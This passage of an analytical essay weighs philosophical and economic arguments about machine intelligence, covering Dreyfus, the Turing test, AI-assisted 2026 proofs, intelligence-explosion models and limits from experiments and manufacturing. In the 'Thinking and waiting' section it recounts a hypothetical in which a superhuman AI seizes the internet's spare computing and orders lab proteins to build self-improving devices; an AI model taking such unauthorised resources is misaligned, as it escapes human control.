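Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion from everyday life. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that AI researchers had misunderstood skill. They assumed that experts follow rules too quickly to notice them, and that a programmer only had to find those rules and write them down. Dreyfus thought it was beginners who follow rules. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking of a rule, and may drive worse when trying to remember it.

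He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, tested this on a chess master, Julio Kaplan. Kaplan had to add up numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing another strong player at five seconds a move. He more than held his own, although the sums left him little attention for working through moves. The brothers took this as evidence that a master recognises what to do in a position and does not need to calculate.

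Dreyfus also argued that rules can't cover every situation. A driver told to "keep a safe distance" needs another rule for rain and another for a funeral procession, and then more rules for deciding which of these applies. People avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing, which make some things in a situation stand out as important before they start reasoning. A computer has none of these, so Dreyfus expected it to fail wherever people rely on common sense.

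He was largely right about the programs of his day, and the field later dropped hand-written rules in favour of neural networks. The Dreyfus brothers saw this possibility in the 1980s but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their bodies and needs. That doubt has held up poorly, because language models pick out what matters in a legal contract or a medical history without having human bodies or needs. The argument may be stronger for plumbing or nursing, where the skill is physical.

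### Complex systems and easy judges

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith gave the most recent argument of this kind in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They say a computer can do only what someone can express in mathematics that it can calculate. The mind, like the weather or an economy, is a complex system. It keeps changing, its parts affect one another in ways that depend on the context, and tiny differences can have large effects. They argue that nobody can write equations accurate enough to reproduce such a system's behaviour, and that human-level AI is therefore impossible.

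The trouble with this argument is that reproducing a particular system differs from doing the same kind of thing. No forecaster can predict the weather on a given day next year, but a computer can easily generate a day of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine can hold a conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said. It only has to find one suitable reply, and there are usually many.

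In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that, for mathematical reasons, no computer could master open-ended human dialogue, and so none would pass the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test with judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When Jones and Bergen told the model GPT-4.5 to play a character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, and Landgrebe and Smith could ask for a much longer test. But people now talk to AI assistants for hours about whatever they like, and the assistants cope with the variety of conversation that Landgrebe and Smith thought no computer could handle.

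Jaron Lanier raised a different worry about the Turing test in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010). If you can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may have become cleverer, or you may have lowered your own standards until it seemed clever. His examples of lowered standards included bankers who trusted algorithms to judge loans and teachers who prepared children for tests that a machine could mark.

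Jones and Bergen's results give him some support. Nearly a quarter of the time, judges picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns people's remarks into questions. A test that depends on a human judge can be no better than the judge, so it helps to look for a stricter test in a subject where success doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

| Argument | What a computer supposedly lacks | What it could therefore never do |
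|---|---|---|
| Searle | The physical powers of a brain | Understand, though it might do anything a person does |
| Bender and Koller | A link between words and the world | Learn meaning from text alone |
| Lucas | The ability to step outside its own rules | Prove one particular true formula, different for each machine |
| Penrose | Insight that no calculation can supply | Match mathematicians at understanding mathematics |
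| Dreyfus | A body and the know-how that goes with it | Show expert skill or common sense in open-ended situations |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Equations that capture a mind | Hold an open-ended conversation, or reach human level |

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is such a subject, and Penrose himself chose it as the place where human insight shows most clearly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on September 8, presents a solution to the question, open for about 90 years, of whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down. They can, and mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity. About 10,000 copies of an AI agent found the proof in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the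 method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it like this. Pretend that each whole number *x* has a chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and add up the chances as far as *n*. The hypothesis is that the total is never wrong by much more than the square root of *n*. Up to a million, the method predicts about 78,630 primes. There are 78,498, so it is off by about 130, well within the square root of a million, which is 1,000. (The "parrots" in Aaronson's title are a joke about a phrase that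 Bender and others coined for language models.)

Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Solving such a problem was a fair test of insight that people had set long before they knew the result.

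Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody could pass this test by charming a judge. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning.

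This doesn't strictly refute Lucas. Gödel's theorem guarantees that each machine will miss some true formula, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be one of those. This does undercut Penrose's conclusion that computers can't match the understanding mathematicians bring to their work, at least if that understanding is supposed to affect what they can prove.

The certificate also illustrates the standard objection to both men. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they can never accept a false theorem, but that proof assumes the ordinary axioms of set theory. Gödel showed that if those axioms are consistent, nobody can prove it from the axioms themselves. Mathematicians rely on them because they have worked so far, so even people who wanted to be as certain as possible had to take consistency on trust, just as a machine would.

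A defender of Penrose could say that the insight was Alpöge's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have managed alone. Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), partly supports this. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simple case, and he found the harder setting that resembled it. But he also says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that one of its suggestions, about how long a certain chain of steps should be, was enough to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

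OpenAI's October release is a better guide to what AI can do with little help. It contained hundreds of new results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. If a mathematician's insight were essential, a single prompt should not have been enough.

The results count against Dreyfus as well. Mathematicians choose an approach using a feel for the subject that they can't put into rules, and he thought such a feel depended on a human way of life. Landgrebe and Smith can answer the results more easily. They accept that computers do well in closed systems such as board games, and a proof in Lean, unlike a conversation, has fixed rules and a definite end. Williams raises a similar possibility, that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

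### Who understands the proof?

Lean's checker works through a proof by the form of the symbols alone, much like the man in Searle's room, and nobody thinks it understands number theory. The people who compiled Alpöge's code are in a similar position for now, because they know the theorem is true but can't say why. Alpöge joked that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure is about 60,000. Aaronson expects that people will need years to extract the ideas and explain them to one another.

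Many mathematicians think this misses the purpose of their subject. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warn that companies racing to collect answers may damage the slow process by which people turn a solution into ideas that students can learn.

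Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives a small example of what people learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about age 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those differ by 6 each time. He didn't prove the theorem, but he found that repeatedly taking differences of the *n*th powers always leads to a constant row, in which every number is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. If a machine had given him the proof, he would not have needed to do the work that led him to this pattern.

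The declaration is about what people understand and takes no position on whether Claude understands anything, so followers of Searle can't cite the medallists as support. The medallists describe a gap between an answer and an explanation. AI may yet help close it, since a model that can find a proof might also learn to explain one.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and hold that an argument no person can follow isn't a proof at all. A proof, they say, gives you reasons that you can check for yourself. That explains well why people value proofs, but it would be odd to conclude that the Riemann hypothesis is still open. The same standard would also cast doubt on some theorems that people proved. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, cites the classification of finite simple groups in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses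 to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Its proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

Nguyen thinks that what counts as understanding in mathematics has always changed, and will now change again to include results that people use without following the proof. Lanier's warning applies more to this change than it did to the proof itself. People can come to expect less of themselves and count a certified answer as understanding because certified answers are easy to get, whereas lower expectations can't get a false theorem past the checkers. People may lower their standards this way even without AI. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about the value of understanding and complains that universities were counting papers and citations long before AI began to produce them.

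## Would machines that improve machines set off an explosion?

According to Good, human-level AI would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". Several critics accept that machines will overtake people but reject this step. An explosion would depend on the machines getting better at research faster than the research gets harder.

### Two years, one year, six months

The simplest case for a runaway comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, whose 1985 model *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then move to the new computers. They think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on:

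2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hardly anyone expects infinitely fast computers, but the sum shows how a process that starts gradually could pass any given speed before a fixed date.

Moravec later found that the speeds don't have to double. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the times (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) still add up to a finite total. If it is only *n* times as fast, the sum of the times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit, so endless improvement would take forever.

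Solomonoff's model makes the strong assumptions that every doubling needs the same amount of research as the last and that factories produce new chips as quickly as researchers design them. It also models speed, whereas Good was writing about intelligence.

### Walsh's objections

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gave six reasons to doubt that self-improving machines would set off an intelligence explosion. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to painfully program much of that intelligence themselves. Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six reasons in *The Singularity May Be Near*, although he had made much the same points as Walsh in a paper published a year before Walsh's.

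Walsh used Vinge's example of a sped-up dog to argue that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decently. Walsh's argument matters less once we grant human-level AI, because a competent scientist who thinks 100 times faster would do a century of thinking in a year.

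Walsh also saw no reason why improvement should take off specifically at human-level intelligence. A machine could be smarter than its makers and still not smart enough to start runaway improvement. Yampolskiy answered with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any calculation a computer can. But that thesis concerns what can be calculated in principle, and runaway improvement depends on how long the calculations take.

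Physics limits every machine, and Walsh suspected that intelligence might have further limits, just as people seem unable to maintain more than 100 to 250 stable relationships. Some mathematical problems are also unsolvable, or take impossibly long to solve, however clever the solver. Yampolskiy replied that the limits may lie so far above us that we would never notice them, and that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve the unsolvable. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* shows that a solver may lose little by accepting an approximate answer. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

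Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it, a point he considered one of his strongest. Neural networks had learned to recognise speech, but this had not made them better at improving neural networks, which people still had to do. He added that people are no better at improving themselves, and that scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century. Yampolskiy replied that a machine superior to people at everything would also be superior at AI research, but he admitted that Walsh's objection was probably the strongest of the six.

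Machines have since begun to do what Walsh said they hadn't. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, found improvements that cut the training time of such models by 1%. The gain is small, and it doesn't show whether the next one would be larger or smaller.

Walsh's remaining objection is diminishing returns. If each improvement is half the size of the last, a machine can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. *Why AI may not foom* points out that Chalmers had already called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to his own argument.

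Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. He is right about the mathematics, but this sum grows very slowly. A machine that improved this way would need 12,367 generations to become ten times as intelligent. At one generation a month, that is more than a thousand years. It would be an explosion only if the generations also became much shorter.

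### A machine that builds a worse machine

Naam tried to quantify diminishing returns. He wrote in 2014 that computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists still struggled to simulate molecules, because even their fastest methods need four times the computing for a molecule twice the size. If designing minds is similar, and the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, then a machine twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself".

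This figure comes from giving the team an ability of 1 and the machine an ability of 2. The machine can do 2 units of work. If making a mind of level *I* takes *I*² units, the machine can make one of level √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of its own level.

This can't be right, because the machine is better at design than the team but builds something worse than the team did. The unstated assumption is that one unit of work produces a mind of level 1. Then the team could only have built a machine as able as itself, but Naam's example begins with a team that has built one twice as able. If a team of ability 1 can build a machine of level 2, then by the same rule that machine can build one of level 2 × √2 = 2.83. The next machines reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and the series levels off at 4.

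In a follow-up post, Naam used a reader's spreadsheet that starts from the corrected assumption. Nearly every version levelled off, and he concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence itself rules out a runaway. But the height of the ceiling varies enormously:

| Difficulty of reaching level *I* | Highest level (original team = 1) |
|---|---|
| *I*³ | 2.8 |
| *I*² | 4 |
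| *I*^1.5 | 8 |
| *I*^1.1 | 2,048 |

A machine 2,048 times as able as the team that started the process would not reassure many people.

The ceiling exists only because every generation gets the same amount of time and starts from nothing. A level 4 machine uses its time to produce another level 4 machine, and the work of all its predecessors is wasted. But researchers usually keep the last design and improve it.

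### When the gains accumulate

Suppose that reaching level *I* takes *I*^*a* units of work in total, all of which counts towards the next level, and that machines of level *I* work at a rate proportional to *I*. A small step up from level *I* costs *a* × *I*^(*a* − 1) units of work for each unit of intelligence gained. Dividing the rate of work by this cost gives the speed at which intelligence grows:

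d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^(2 − *a*),

where *k* is a constant. Everything depends on *a*. When *a* is 1, a machine twice as able works twice as fast, but its next doubling also takes twice as much work, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When *a* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, as in Solomonoff's model. When *a* is above 1, each doubling is slower.

The table shows what happens if the machines start at level 1 and are at first gaining one level a year:

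| *a* | Level after 1 year | Level after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Infinite after 2 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Naam's own case, where *a* is 2, now has no ceiling. The machines gain one level every year for as long as they keep working, so he was right that squared difficulty prevents an explosion.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In chess, adding computing power brings diminishing gains in skill. If machine design is similar, so that the speed of improvement grows only as the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows just slightly faster than linearly. The post presents this only as a possibility, but if it is possible, Good was wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

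The word "infinite" in the table comes from treating improvement as perfectly continuous. In reality, each new system takes time to design, train and test. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time, and proves that, however large each improvement is, intelligence can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

That result still leaves room for explosive growth. If no doubling in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, nearly four years in, speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. Although this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, people living through it would probably call it an explosion.

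### Is there one thing to improve?

The equation treats intelligence as a single quantity, and some critics reject that assumption before even considering *a*. Hanson made this point as satire in "The Betterness Explosion", a June 2011 post that *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists among his main writings on AI. He imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness. This person uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory, and after a few rounds is ready to take over the world. We don't worry about this because "better" only sums up many separate qualities, and no single trick improves them all. Hanson thinks "intelligence" similarly sums up how well someone does on many mental tasks.

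He did expect machines to become better than people at almost all of those tasks, but he doubted that one small project could go from being weaker than a single person to overpowering everyone else within weeks. That is a good reason to doubt one kind of hard take-off, though the AI industry as a whole could still improve at a runaway pace even if no single project did.

Kelly went further in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He denies that intelligence is a single scale on which people rank above animals and machines are about to overtake people. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. On this view, "smarter than humans" has no meaning, and we should expect AI to produce many kinds of unfamiliar minds. One of the minds he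 lists could create a mind greater than itself "but no more".

Good's argument requires only one ability to keep growing, the ability to design AI, so it can hold even if intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. A machine with enough of that ability could set off a runaway even if it lacked unrelated ones, such as finding acorns. Training language models on large amounts of text also improved them at law, medicine and programming together, which suggests that mental abilities are less separate than Hanson and Kelly supposed.

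But a version of Kelly's objection still applies to AI design, which is not a single skill either. A machine may become superb at problems where a computer can score each attempt, yet remain poor at choosing which problems are worth working on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by separating narrow from broad capabilities. Progress could accelerate in the narrow capabilities alone.

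Kelly also said he looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially and found none. He asked Kurzweil, who answered that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing, so ability rises one level at a time. Kelly thought this sounded like the opposite of an explosion.

Whether progress counts as exponential depends partly on how it is measured. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of rating points each year, which is a linear trend. But the rating scale is logarithmic, and every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the odds have grown exponentially. METR measures AI by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI can complete about half the time. By that measure, AI has improved exponentially for years. But even an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI never failed at the kind of tasks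 METR sets.

### Do ideas run out too fast?

Thorstad makes the most thorough case against the explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that intelligence is a single quantity and that machines may approach the human level, but gives five reasons to doubt that growth would then run away: the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence; good ideas get harder to find; a single bottleneck can hold up all progress; physical resources run out; and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

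Thorstad calls the claim extraordinary because it requires the growth to last. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares such models with a famous one from 1960, which fitted the history of world population well and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth had accelerated for a long time, but the acceleration stopped, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

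Thorstad's last reason is that exponentially growing computing power has brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a strong reply to anyone who infers growth in intelligence from Moore's law. The argument works less well for chess and Go, where the gains look steady partly because of the rating scale.

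There is better evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because the industry put far more into research.

An 18-fold fall sounds fatal to Solomonoff, who assumed no fall at all. But it took place over 43 years, in which chips doubled about 21 times, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. Researchers who are twice as fast and have 14% more to do finish in 57% of the time. Solomonoff's sum becomes

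2 + 1.14 + 0.65 + 0.37 + … ≈ 4.7.

Diminishing returns as steep as those in the chip industry would delay his explosion by about eight months. In the growth equation, they correspond to an *a* of about 0.2, far below the dividing line. The chip industry never exploded because faster chips did not produce more chip researchers, so companies had to hire them.

The calculation describes an imaginary industry in which research is the only thing that takes time, and Thorstad could object to that. But it shows that a fall in research productivity can't settle on its own whether an explosion would happen. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper similarly commented that standard models of economic growth predict an explosion once AI can replace workers, even though they assume that ideas get harder to find. Another commenter replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive.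 They were one of his five reasons, the commenter said, and his main complaint was that nobody had given an argument strong enough to outweigh all five.

Thorstad seems right about the arguments he examined. Chalmers tried to show that more intelligent designers produce proportionately better designs by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. As Thorstad says, this is one example from the very beginning of a field, when easy discoveries still remained. Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant effort had doubled the power of computers every 18 months, but the effort had in fact grown enormously.

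The value of *a* for AI software matters most, and economists have tried to estimate it from the history of computer programs. The best-known attempt is by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Whitfill and Wu say it found that the returns may be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence is imperfect and varies between kinds of program.

### What thinking can't replace

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is a more serious problem for Solomonoff than Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns. By Brooks's formula, making nine-tenths of a process instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. New chips need mines, power stations and factories that take years to build. Most people who expect an explosion soon therefore expect it to happen in software alone, on computers that already exist.

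Software research has its own bottleneck in computing power, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. A million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers to become available. Or they might design smaller, cleverer experiments, so that the shortage hardly slows them.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether extra thinking can make up for scarce computing by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay. If a lab can easily substitute computing for researchers, it should respond by buying a lot more computing for each employee. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make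 up for scarce computing, and a software explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, scarce computing limits progress. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advanced, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

Their first estimate was 2.58, which favours an explosion. It fell to −0.10 when they accounted for the need for experiments to grow with the models, and so measured how many experiments a lab can run at close to full scale. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

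The same figures therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption that nobody has tested. There are only 27 figures, one for each lab in each year, and some are little better than guesses. Whitfill and Wu knew from a news report that in 2024 OpenAI had spent a third as much on computing for research as for training, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

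People may be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better AI helps by doing more work on the same computers and by taking over some of the human tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, the remaining human tasks eventually hold up everything else. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those would stop an explosion first.

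Some readers of Harris's summary thought this line of argument too pessimistic, because developers work around shortages. If they run short of text, they can look for methods that learn from less, or use spare computing to generate more. Such workarounds have often succeeded, but each one takes time, and an explosion depends on saving time.

### The loop in 2026

AI now does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a share of the work is a poor measure of speed. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at the same pace as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

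Claude presumably also speeds up much of the other 74%. In METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He infers this from the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In February, Kwa had presented a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

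However, AI could automate research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress even if companies stop adding staff and computing power. In their account, better algorithms usually make further ones harder to find, because the easy ideas have gone, but they also make AI more capable, which speeds up the search. Progress accelerates by itself only if, with both effects combined, a 1% improvement in the algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

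To apply this test, they measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared. These gains compound, so the gap grows with each point. Ten points make research 2.4 times as productive at 9%, compared with four times at 15%.

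On this evidence, no explosion was under way in September 2026. But the 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and people judge this badly. The programmers whom AI slowed down in METR's early 2025 trial believed it had sped them up. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%. Even if it did, the acceleration might be brief. As the table of growth rates showed, a process heading for infinity and one heading for 36 can look similar after a year.

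The most dramatic evidence is that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. Pachocki (2026) published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain calculated that the rate of decline rose from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156. An explosion might begin with a sudden acceleration like this.

The bend could also be the catching-up that gw suspects. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms, and gw thinks anyone who credits AI with the bend has to rule this explanation out first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using computing more efficiently rather than using more of it. That would fit an explosion better, but people also find efficient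 methods.

Broader measures of ability don't show the same bend. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide the bend in one measure or exaggerate it in another.

Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries about how to train models could come as early as 2027, with AI making some of them. No one could tell from the loss curve alone whether that had started an explosion, because loss can fall quickly for as long as OpenAI keeps adding computers and staff, even if AI contributes nothing. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish information that would distinguish an explosion from the effect of added resources: how fast their algorithms are improving, how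 they divide their spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* would add the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one major model to the next. gw estimates that this is currently five or six months at OpenAI, including three or four for the training run itself, which cleverer researchers can't shorten unless they also find a quicker way to train.

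## Would superhuman software transform the world quickly?

Some critics accept that machines may become superhuman and deny only that the world would then change beyond recognition in a short time. Even if a software explosion happened and, within a year, programs did all intellectual work better than people, new medicines would still need trials and power stations would still need concrete.

### Thinking and waiting

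In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly coined the term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a Singularity Institute scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and, in a few more hours, works out how proteins fold. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories. The proteins arrive by courier two days later and, when mixed, form a tiny device that can build better devices. Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on February 12, 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

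Kelly argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading the existing research, because the answer isn't in it. Researchers have to run experiments, and the cells age at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Fast simulations don't remove the delay, since someone has to check them against real-world results. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, but he doesn't expect instant discoveries.

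AlphaFold has since predicted protein shapes without a new experiment for each one, which is much of what the scenario required for proteins, so computation can replace some laboratory work. But it was trained on shapes that laboratories had measured over about half a century, and the scenario's self-building devices did not follow within days.

George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, draws on manufacturing to argue against a rapid transformation in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He writes that suppliers send the wrong part and chips warp in the oven. He was responding to a scenario illustrated with a data centre in the ocean, and he asks, "Did you consider the barnacles?" He adds that a boat from China takes three weeks, and that a factory takes three months to make a chip even though people are barely involved.

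Suppose a new device needs nine months of design, three months of chip manufacturing and three weeks of shipping by sea. A machine that could design it instantly would cut the total from nearly 13 months to less than four. The company could bring out new models more than three times as often, which would transform its business but is far from a hard take-off.

Kelly and Hotz are describing discovery and construction. Mathematical discovery doesn't require a laboratory, and AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. Breaking into a computer doesn't require building anything physical either, so superhuman software might do damage much faster than it could build anything.

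### When one thing becomes free

A simple example shows why slow work matters to the whole economy. Imagine 100 workers, of whom 20 provide information, such as software, accounts and advice. The other 80 provide everything else, including houses, meals and nursing. People want the two in fixed proportions. Then AI makes information free, and the 20 workers move to the other jobs:

- Output of everything else rises from 80 units to 100, which is 25% more.
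- The supply of information rises by 25% to match, at no cost.
- Everyone is 25% better off.

If the change takes ten years, it adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. After that, making the software a thousand times better adds no further growth, and the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at building, cooking and nursing.

This is Brooks's formula for programmers applied to an economy. A reader of *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005) made the same point with Amdahl's law, computer engineers' version of the formula. The size of the slow part matters a great deal. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work instead of one-fifth, the gain would be tenfold, or 26% a year if spread over ten years.

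Jobs where productivity grows slowly also take up a growing share of spending. Their wages rise even when their productivity doesn't, because employers have to compete for workers. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely* notes that this process, the Baumol effect, helps preserve employment when machines replace workers elsewhere.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

When something gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it relative to other things. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that the economic effect of cheaper computing depends on how much more they buy. His *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) dismisses most of Kurzweil's book but takes Moore's law seriously. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. Computers might then do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy would carry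 on as usual. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, and each activity would begin to improve as fast as computers do.

The elasticity of demand measures which of these is happening. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The table below shows what happens in an economy that initially spends $5 of every $100 on computing when the price of computing falls a thousandfold and total spending stays at $100. The last column assumes that computing keeps improving by 41% a year (doubling every two years) and everything else by 1%.

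| Elasticity | Computing bought | Spending on computing | Growth of the economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | $0.16 | 1.1% a year |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | $5 | 3% a year |
| 1.2 | About 4,000 times as much | $20 | 9% a year |
| 1.5 | About 32,000 times as much | $158, which is impossible | Up to 41% a year |

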